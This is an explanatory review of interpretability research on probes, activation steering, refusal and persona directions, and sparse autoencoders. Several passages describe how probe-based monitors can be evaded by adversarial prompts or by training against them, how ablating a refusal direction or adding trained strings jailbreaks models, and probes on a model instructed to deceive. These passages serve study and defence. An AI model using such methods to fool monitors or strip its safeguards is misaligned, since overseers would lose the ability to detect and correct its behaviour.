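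Removing a property can make it look unused if the removal misses a second copy. In the two-coordinate model, deleting b leaves the output at 3a. A second probe would find a, but the procedure deletes only what a linear classifier can detect. Later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. Elazar and colleagues sometimes saw probe accuracy rise again in the layers after a removal.

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and remove other information along with the property. A word's grammatical role is correlated with its position in the sentence, so deleting the role may also delete information about the position. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its final step. This restored the predictions for most properties, but accuracy for dependencies recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had probably destroyed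 something else as well. Removing more directions reduces the risk of missing a copy but increases the risk of damaging unrelated information.

The same difficulty affects recent negative results. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with 0.77 accuracy, but an ablation based on the probe changed only three outputs, as many as a control edit with an unrelated token. The model may not use this information, or it may use a copy that the ablation missed.

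Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe's direction into smaller parts in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the autoencoder's latents by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each affected the choice between "True" and "False". The top 16 latents in each ranking had only two in common. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones.

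The gap was narrower, 12% against 8.5%, on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used for the rankings. Latents chosen partly for their influence would also be expected to have more influence. The more informative result is that the other latents had so little effect, although they made up much of what the probe read. The influential latents did not control honesty either. In one set of 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve.

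### Detecting a made-up country

A model can distinguish real things from invented ones internally and still make up answers about the invented ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a logistic probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model fabricated an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The difference between the two sets' mean activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often.

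Part of this separation may be superficial. The length of the name's input embedding, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83% of cases correctly. But the output of one attention head also distinguished obscure real things from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the signal does not come only from invented-sounding names.

Galeone and colleagues then measured the angle between the directions for detecting and refusing. They built a refusal direction by averaging the unembedding vectors of words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracting the average for words such as "Yes" and "The". The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The difference of means had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and a second detection direction, built from words such as "Unfortunately" and "Paris", had a cosine of 0.12.

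They regard a cosine of 0.12 as a small but real alignment, because similar values (up to 0.20) appeared in four models and chance would give about 0.02. But the two word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

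Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the angle does not predict whether steering will work. Gemma normally puts marks around JSON, a data format, to display it as code. A direction built from two tokens detected these marks and, when added, removed them every time, yet it was nearly at right angles to a difference of means for the same behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about invented things without any steering.

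The interventions are better evidence of the gap than the angles are. The word-based detection direction gave partial control, lowering fabrication from about 70% to 40%. With the direction rotated 15° towards refusal, refusals rose from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler inventions, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. It is unclear whether the rotation itself helped, because in a smaller trial every angle from 0° to 90° produced refusal rates of 80% to 90%.

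### Probes as monitors

A monitor can predict a behaviour without reading its cause. As long as b copies a, reading b predicts the output as well as reading a does. The monitor's usefulness depends on how often it is right on the inputs it will receive and how much compute it takes to run.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to catch misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe developing probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs over 10,000 times less than using a language model to classify each prompt. Their best probes classified prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried combining the two, using the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sending the other prompts, about 8%, to Flash. This had a lower error rate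 than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

False alarms are a serious problem for such a system because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with an attack, and a probe catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of harmless prompts, then out of a million prompts it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A probe can have a high AUROC and still raise this many false alarms.

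Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. A plain linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 50 harmful tokens score 4 and every other token scores −1, the average is 1.5 in a 100-token prompt but −0.98 in a 10,000-token prompt. The new probes instead take the highest score, or the highest average over a short stretch of text. They also pass the activations through a small MLP first, so their success is not evidence that a single direction represents harmful requests.

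A monitor that relies on a by-product of a behaviour becomes unreliable when one occurs without the other. This can happen on new kinds of input, as it did with the deception probes. An attacker can also cause it by searching for prompts that keep the probe's score low but still get the harmful answer. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt in this way.

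A developer can cause the same failure by training the model against the probe. If training penalises high values of b, the model can learn to keep b low without changing a, so the probe's readings improve but the model's behaviour stays the same. A probe on a would be harder to evade, but the model might still learn to produce the behaviour in another way.

A direction that is useful for monitoring may also be a poor choice for steering. Ying and colleagues found a truth direction that worked as a probe across many kinds of truth, but steering Llama 3.1 8B along it slightly lowered the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, by 0.07. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly raised it, by 0.05 on average. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

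## What does activation steering show?

Activation steering changes activations along a chosen direction, whereas a probe only reads them. Researchers use it to test whether the direction affects the output, and developers are interested in using it to control a model without retraining it or lengthening its prompt.

### Making a vector and applying it

A researcher usually makes a steering vector from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In contrastive activation addition, a widely used method, both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but each ends with a different answer. One answer shows the behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and the other does not. The researcher records the activation at each answer, subtracts the second from the first, and averages these differences over all pairs. The result is a difference of means, which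 can also serve as a probe. If two pairs give differences of (2, 1) and (1, 3), the average is (1.5, 2), and scaling it to length one gives d = (0.6, 0.8).

There are three common ways to edit an activation h along d. The researcher can add a multiple of d, remove the projection onto d (directional ablation), or set the projection to a chosen value q. For h = (2, 1), which has a projection of 2, the results are:

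| Edit | Formula | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 5 | h + αd | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Directional ablation | h − (h · d)d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Setting, q = 4 | h + (q − h · d)d | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |

All three edits change only the projection of h onto d. Addition shifts every input's projection by the same amount, so it preserves their order. Ablation and setting give every input the same projection, which erases any information the projection carried. Ablation is setting with q = 0, and zero need not be a neutral value. If harmless prompts normally have a projection of about 3, ablation changes their activations too.

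### Turning refusal on and off

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) steered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones at different layers and token positions. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts.

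Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, which shows that a higher projection onto it can cause refusal. Ablating it at every layer and token made them answer many of the harmful requests they had refused before, so those refusals depended on something the ablation removes.

The two sets of prompts differed in harmfulness, so the direction may represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, and acknowledge that its meaning is unclear.

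Ablation had little effect on most benchmarks, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) measured drops of 3.0 to 8.3 points on seven models when they ablated a difference-of-means direction. They then used gradient descent to look for a less damaging direction. Training penalised a direction if the model still refused harmful requests after the direction was ablated, still answered harmless ones after it was added, or changed its answers to harmless ones after it was ablated.

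The new directions removed refusal about as well as the difference of means and cut the TruthfulQA losses by 40% on average. On Gemma 2 9B, the new direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 56.7, while the difference of means lowered it to 52.8. The difference of means therefore seems to include components that matter for other tasks but aren't needed to control refusal.

### More than one refusal direction

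The claim that a single direction mediates refusal could mean that editing one direction is enough to change refusal, or that the model has only one such direction. The 2024 experiments support the first reading but could not establish the second, because they did not include a search for other directions that work as well.

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones of directions that control refusal. A two-dimensional cone contains every direction made by mixing two perpendicular vectors in non-negative amounts. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The team trained cones so that any direction inside would control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested, although the worst directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

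Finding many directions that control refusal does not necessarily mean that a model has many refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation (a, b) has a + b greater than 6, and a harmful prompt gives the activation (5, 5). Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 5), and ablating (0, 1) leaves (5, 0). Either edit lowers the sum to 5, which prevents the refusal. Ablating any direction between these two also prevents it, so there is a cone of refusal directions even though refusal depends only on the sum.

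The stronger evidence comes from testing whether the directions affect one another. Wollschläger and colleagues first found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-of-means direction. Ablating either one still changed how far activations in later layers pointed along the other, because the layers in between compute non-linear functions of the whole activation. They therefore trained further directions with a penalty on this interaction. Several of these nearly independent directions controlled refusal better than random ones, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-of-means direction.

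This suggests that refusal has several partly separate causes, but the test of independence covers only the last token of the prompt and one measure of interaction. The researchers also trained every direction on the same target answers, which they had produced by steering with the difference of means, and they note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They then trained strings of text to lower the model's alignment with one of the new directions and to elicit harmful answers. Adding these strings to prompts jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that a prompt can change the model's alignment with the direction, but because the strings were trained to do so, the result is weak evidence on whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

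People also use "refusal" for quite different behaviours. A model may decline to write hate speech, to answer a question with missing information, or to say what it had for breakfast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 such categories. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

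They steered with each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In a separate test, they ablated each direction and counted how many refusals of prompts labelled harmful disappeared. These are some of the results for Gemma:

| Prompts used to make the direction | Harmful requests refused after addition | Harmless requests refused after addition | Refusals removed by ablation |
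|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 100% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | 0.0% |
| A mixture of all 11 categories | not tested | not tested | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues describe steering as a single control knob because every direction they used made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, without making it better at telling them apart. The choice of direction did affect the wording of the model's responses. The direction derived from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not a person, while the direction derived from incomplete requests made it respond with short expressions of confusion.

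The additions in the table are so strong that the models refuse nearly every request, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. At lower strengths, the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually. The direction from incomplete requests was an exception on Qwen 7B, leaving both refusal rates close to their original 50%.

A shared component could explain why addition works with any of the directions while ablation works only with the mixture. Suppose each of the 11 directions combines, in equal parts, a shared component and a component of its own. If all these components are perpendicular, any two of the 11 directions have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose also that refusal depends only on the shared component, and that a harmful prompt has a value of 10 there and zero on the others. Adding any one of the 11 directions at strength 20 raises the shared value by about 14. Ablating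 one direction lowers it from 10 to 5, while ablating the average of all 11 lowers it to about 0.8.

However, Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the safety direction removed most refusals of unsafe requests but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% in the table.

The term "the refusal direction" can wrongly suggest that a model has exactly one. Researchers obtain such a direction from particular prompts at a particular layer, and other prompts or another search method can produce a different direction with much the same effect.

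### Steering a persona

Persona vectors are directions that represent character traits or roles a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) credit Chen and colleagues (2025) with showing that such directions can control a model's character, and that later stages of training can shift a model along them in unexpected ways. They used similar methods to look for a direction that distinguishes a chatbot's usual helpful persona from the others it can adopt.

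To find the Assistant Axis, researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that another language model judged not to express the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average across the roles that the model fully adopted.

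Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to take on a new identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered Qwen. With some steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. With more, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also produced mystical prose at high steering strengths. Stronger steering can therefore produce a different behaviour, not just more of the same one.

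Lu and colleagues next tried 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received only the harmful question. Steering towards the assistant lowered the share of harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts, often because the model turned to a harmless version of the request instead of refusing.

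Adding the same vector everywhere also changes conversations in which nothing is wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection onto the axis, v, falls below a floor, τ:

h becomes h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

A floor of 4 raises a projection of 2 to 4 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, close to the ordinary assistant's average. Applying the floor to eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

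That is a substantial effect, but a model that originally gave harmful answers to 65% of the jailbreaks would still give them to 26% after a 60% cut. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The axis does not measure harmfulness as such. In Qwen, the projection onto the axis during a role-play correlated only moderately with how often the model then answered harmful questions. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the assistant persona allows the model to take on harmful characters but does not guarantee that it will.

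*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If the ordinary assistant had an average projection of 3 in another language, an English floor of 4 would alter its normal answers even when its persona had not drifted.

### Variation between prompts

Steering can have a positive average effect even when it fails on many prompts. If it raises a model's preference for an answer by 3 on 55 prompts and lowers it by 2 on another 45, the average is a gain of 0.75, although steering had the wrong effect on nearly half of the prompts.

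In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about personality and attitudes. For each prompt, they took the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line. A positive slope means that steering works as intended. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative.

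Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the desired answer, so the vector should not have contained a simple preference for one letter. Yet steering worked better when the desired answer was B on one dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A on another about a model's awareness of what it is. For other datasets, the format explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

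They also made vectors with ordinary prompts and applied them after an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well in the original setting usually worked in the new one, but the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback because steering is often meant to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

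Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict these failures on 36 datasets, again with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (2, 1) and (1, 3) have cosines of 0.89 and 0.95 with their average, which is the steering vector. Differences of (4, −1) and (−1, 5) give the same vector, but their cosines with it are only 0.39 and 0.67. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector.

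A researcher can check both before steering. Braun takes them as signs that one direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours. This is plausible, but noisy datasets could produce the same pattern. Tan and colleagues mention small or low-quality datasets as one possible reason why steering failed for some behaviours. Braun also found that seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, much like the various refusal directions.

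Both reliability studies used fairly small models from 2023 and 2024 and measured a choice between two answers. Their failure rates may not apply to newer models or to longer responses, where strong steering can also damage the text itself. Lu and colleagues saw output quality fall when they steered too far from the assistant.

### Strength, layer and token

The right steering strength depends on the model. Joad and colleagues used α = 100 for Gemma 2 9B, 15 for Qwen 7B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, all with directions of length one. These numbers are not directly comparable, because activations can be much longer in one model than in another. Lu and colleagues account for this by expressing strength relative to the average activation length at the steered layer. Even then, a strong addition may push the activation's projection onto the steering direction outside its natural range.

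The best layer can be stable across behaviours. Tan and colleagues found that layer 13 of Llama 2 and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 worked well for many datasets. But the best layer can differ between edits. For Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues took the direction for addition from layer 16 and the one for ablation from layer 12, at a different token. The choice of layer and token can also determine whether an experiment succeeds. For many of the models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, particularly in the Qwen 2.5 family, the difference of means at most layers and tokens had too many side effects to be useful.

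### What a successful edit establishes

A successful intervention shows the effect of the particular edit that the researcher tested. For example, Joad and colleagues added vectors at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with a strength of 100, and their results don't show how the model ordinarily refuses. Che and Li therefore treat addition, ablation and replacement with an observed value as different interventions that each need their own evidence.

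Researchers can make a more specific claim if they also measure behaviour that should stay the same. In *LangFIR* (2026), Wong, Sajjad and Siddique did this for directions tied to individual languages, which they obtained from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating two Portuguese directions per layer made the model substantially worse at predicting Portuguese text but had a negligible effect on the other languages they tested. General damage to the model would probably have affected those languages too, so the result is good evidence that the directions matter specifically for Portuguese.

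The same edit had almost no effect for English. Llama clearly processes English, so its English directions can't be missing. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is spread over many directions and mixed with general concepts. If so, removing two directions would make little difference.

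## How does a sparse autoencoder work?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a language model's activations and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. It needs no labelled examples, whereas a researcher building a probe or a steering vector has to decide beforehand what to look for and collect examples of it. Wong and colleagues chose their language directions from such a dictionary.

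According to the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, an activation is a sum of features. An SAE is meant to recover the features from that sum. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. When there are more possible features than dimensions, many different combinations give the same sum, so the answer depends on the assumption that only a few features are present at a time.

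### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a value for each unit, or latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here x is the activation, wᵢ is the list of encoder weights for latent i, and bᵢ is a constant. A latent is active on a token if its value is above zero. The second layer, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active latents:

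x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, c is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The language model stays fixed, and training adjusts w, b, d and c to minimise the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the value of every active latent, and λ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, in the penalty because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the values small and the directions long. Without a penalty, an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly from meaningless latents, with just two for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative.

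Suppose an SAE has three latents with the decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one, and c is zero. There are two simple ways to rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly:

| Latents used | Sum of values |
|---|---|
| 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 |
| 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) | 2.8 |

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the L1 penalty is 2.0λ in the first and 2.8λ in the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward using the single latent.

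This preference comes from the loss and is not evidence about the model. The first two directions might stand for "in French" and "about law". The model might compute these features separately and add both to the residual stream, or it might have one feature for French legal text. In both cases, the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the SAE would use the third latent.

The encoder also has to keep the other two latents off. If each latent's encoder weights equaled its decoder direction, with no constant added, the latents would have values of 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the decoder would output (2.4, 3.2), twice the activation. Training can prevent this by making some encoder weights negative. With encoder weights of (1, −0.75), for example, the first latent has a value of 1.2 on the activation (1.2, 0) but 0 on (1.2, 1.6).

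Many papers call the latents "features", which takes for granted that each one matches something the model represents.

### Other ways to keep the latents sparse

The L1 penalty makes the latents' values too small. If an activation is exactly 2d, where d is the direction of one latent and has length one, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's value. The loss is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the latent gets a value of 1.8 instead of 2. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains how newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A gated SAE uses one set of weights to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its value, and applies the penalty only to the first.

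A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values on each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of using an L1 penalty. The researcher fixes the exact number of active latents by choosing k, but a simple token gets as many as a complicated one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Training can then penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values.

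If the encoder gives three latents the values 0.3, 1 and 2 before the last step, the rules have these results:

| Rule | Final values |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.3, 1, 2 |
| ReLU, with each constant lower by 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 0, 1, 2 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0, 0, 2 |

An ordinary ReLU latent can ignore weak signals only by reducing strong ones too. JumpReLU avoids this. All of these designs still favour explanations with few latents, so none removes the ambiguity about French legal text. *ScopeSAE* (2026) adds that each design learns from one layer chosen in advance, so its dictionary can contain only what is present at that layer.

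### How latents get their names

After training, the latents have numbers but no names. To interpret one, a researcher usually starts by reading the texts on which its values are highest. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent whose top examples were in Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

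The examples that activate a latent most strongly can make it seem to match a concept more closely than it does. Where the Arabic latent had a value above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but where it was barely active, only 25% were. It was also inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" in several examples, where a different latent was active.

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so researchers give each latent's top examples to a language model and have it write a short description. To score the description, they give it to a model that has not seen the latent's values and have that model predict them on new text. The score is higher when the predictions are closer to the real values. For example, the description "Arabic script" would lead the model to predict too high a value on "al-", which would lower the score.

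Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for both steps on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the latents scored significantly higher on average. They also asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a description fitted the texts on which a latent was active. Ratings were high for the texts that most strongly activated four latents they had picked as easy to interpret. They found it harder to measure how often a latent is inactive on text that fits its description, which this test does not show.

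A researcher can also name a latent after its effect on the output. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it would make more likely if the later layers did nothing. This is only a rough guide for a latent in the middle of a model, so researchers also ablate the latent or raise its value to see how the predictions change. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Because the SAE learns only from activations, not from the model's output, a match between the two kinds of label is some evidence that the latent matters to the model's computation.

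A label based on when a latent is active can differ from one based on its effect on the model's output. The encoder determines when the latent is active, while its effect depends on the decoder direction and on what later layers do with it. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents was most active on the word "the" in mathematical writing, and it made words such as "denominator" more likely. The first kind of label would mention "the", and the second would mention mathematical nouns.

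Some latents have no fixed effect on the model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents that were active on nearly all examples of a task, such as copying a word that appeared earlier in the prompt. They then ablated each latent on many prompts and compared the changes in the logits. The changes consistently pointed in one direction for only three of the 239 latent-task pairs.

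Still, ablating nine of these latents together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that involved learning arbitrary labels for groups of words, while ablating nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a latent involved in copying has to support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no list of output words could describe it.

Among latents that help the model recall a city's country, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects in a single consistent direction, though one might expect steadier effects from such latents. More had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and over half fitted none of the patterns Hoang and colleagues tested for. All the results come from one layer of one small model.

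The gap between the two kinds of label also affects searches for a useful latent. In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents access to dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B and asked them to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the best agent's choices scored 93 for separating texts that expressed the concept from those that didn't, and latents chosen by experts scored 99. On a separate scale for steering, the best agent's choices scored 31 and the experts' scored 58. Some of the experts' latents came from public presets for steering, which probably widened the gap in steering scores.

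### From a one-layer model to open collections

Two groups published influential SAE studies in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, built on earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

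Bricken and colleagues used an SAE instead of a more powerful dictionary learning algorithm because they worried that a stronger one might extract features from the activations that the model itself could not recover. An SAE's encoder is much like an MLP layer, so it should be roughly as good as the model at recovering features.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the smallest SAE, 82% of the latents they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the SAE was not simply recovering individual neurons.

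One latent in the largest SAE was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent's value at ten times the highest they had observed, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered towards the bridge, called Golden Gate Claude.

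Changing a latent's value from f to v adds (v − f)d to the activation, where d is the latent's direction in the dictionary, so this is a form of activation steering. The result shows that the direction can produce behaviour that fits the label, though the value used was far outside the latent's natural range.

Another latent seemed to represent errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Setting the latent to three times its maximum value made Claude produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a strongly negative value made Claude give the result that faulty code would have produced without the fault. These examples are more informative than the bridge example because the latent had several distinct effects that we would expect from its label, but they were hand-picked,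 and the values were again extreme.

OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 at about the same time. Open collections of SAEs were important because outside researchers could not run experiments on the internals of either company's model. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, in 2024. The agents in Tan, He and colleagues' study searched Gemma Scope dictionaries. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. Llama Scope provided SAEs for Llama 3.1.

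*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. The SAEs have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 can be active on a token. In one demonstration, a model switched to Chinese partway through its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

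### What gets lost

An SAE reconstructs activations only approximately. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions left at most 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a Gemma Scope SAE with about 38 active latents per token left 23% unexplained.

Such percentages depend heavily on which activations a researcher counts. The Qwen team excluded extremely long activations, which often occur at the first token of a text, from its training data. When *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* included all activations in its test, the error of one Qwen-Scope SAE was slightly larger than the variance, so always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate.

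A small error in the activations could still have a large effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The replacement reduced performance by 21% as much as deleting the activations did. With 131,072 latents, the figure was 5.5%. They warn against reading the remaining 79% or 94.5% as the share of the model they understand, since some of the latents may not be interpretable.

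Larger dictionaries help, but many of their latents can go unused. In the largest SAE for Claude, about 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. The Qwen team reduced this problem by adding a term to the loss, and they report a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of their SAEs.

Larger SAEs may still fail to rebuild part of the activations, which *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) calls "dark matter". SAEs of different sizes and sparsities did badly on largely the same tokens, which suggests that they systematically miss something. Engels hypothesizes that some features are active most of the time, and a method that assumes sparsity would be poorly suited to those.

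The reconstruction error can also distort experiments. If a researcher edits one latent and passes the reconstruction to the next layer, both the edit and the error affect the output. Hoang and colleagues avoided this by comparing reconstructions with and without the latent, or by adding the original error back after the edit.

Even in an accurate SAE, the number of latents for a concept depends on how many latents the SAE has in total. In an SAE with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three. One was active mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that encode readable text. With 16,384, they found many more. This is called feature splitting. Another SAE had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. Feature splitting can reveal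 distinctions that nobody thought to look for, such as the one between base64 strings that encode readable text and those that don't. But it also means that researchers can't find out how many concepts a model has by counting latents.

Splitting can also cause a general latent to stay inactive on some of the text it should cover, a problem known as feature absorption. In the three-latent example, the first latent stands for French, but it has a value of zero on French legal text because the third latent already supplies the French part of the activation. The first latent's top examples would all be in French, so "French text" would look like a good label, but anyone who used the latent to detect French would miss the legal documents. The L1 penalty encourages this because it is lower when one specific latent is active than when two general ones are.

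Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent absorption. They order the latents and train several reconstructions at once. The first uses a small group at the start of the list, the next uses a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If, for example, the first group contains only the latents for French and law, and both were zero on (1.2, 1.6), the first reconstruction would have a squared error of 1.2² + 1.6² = 4. Training therefore keeps both active, and the latent for French legal text would not improve the reconstruction.

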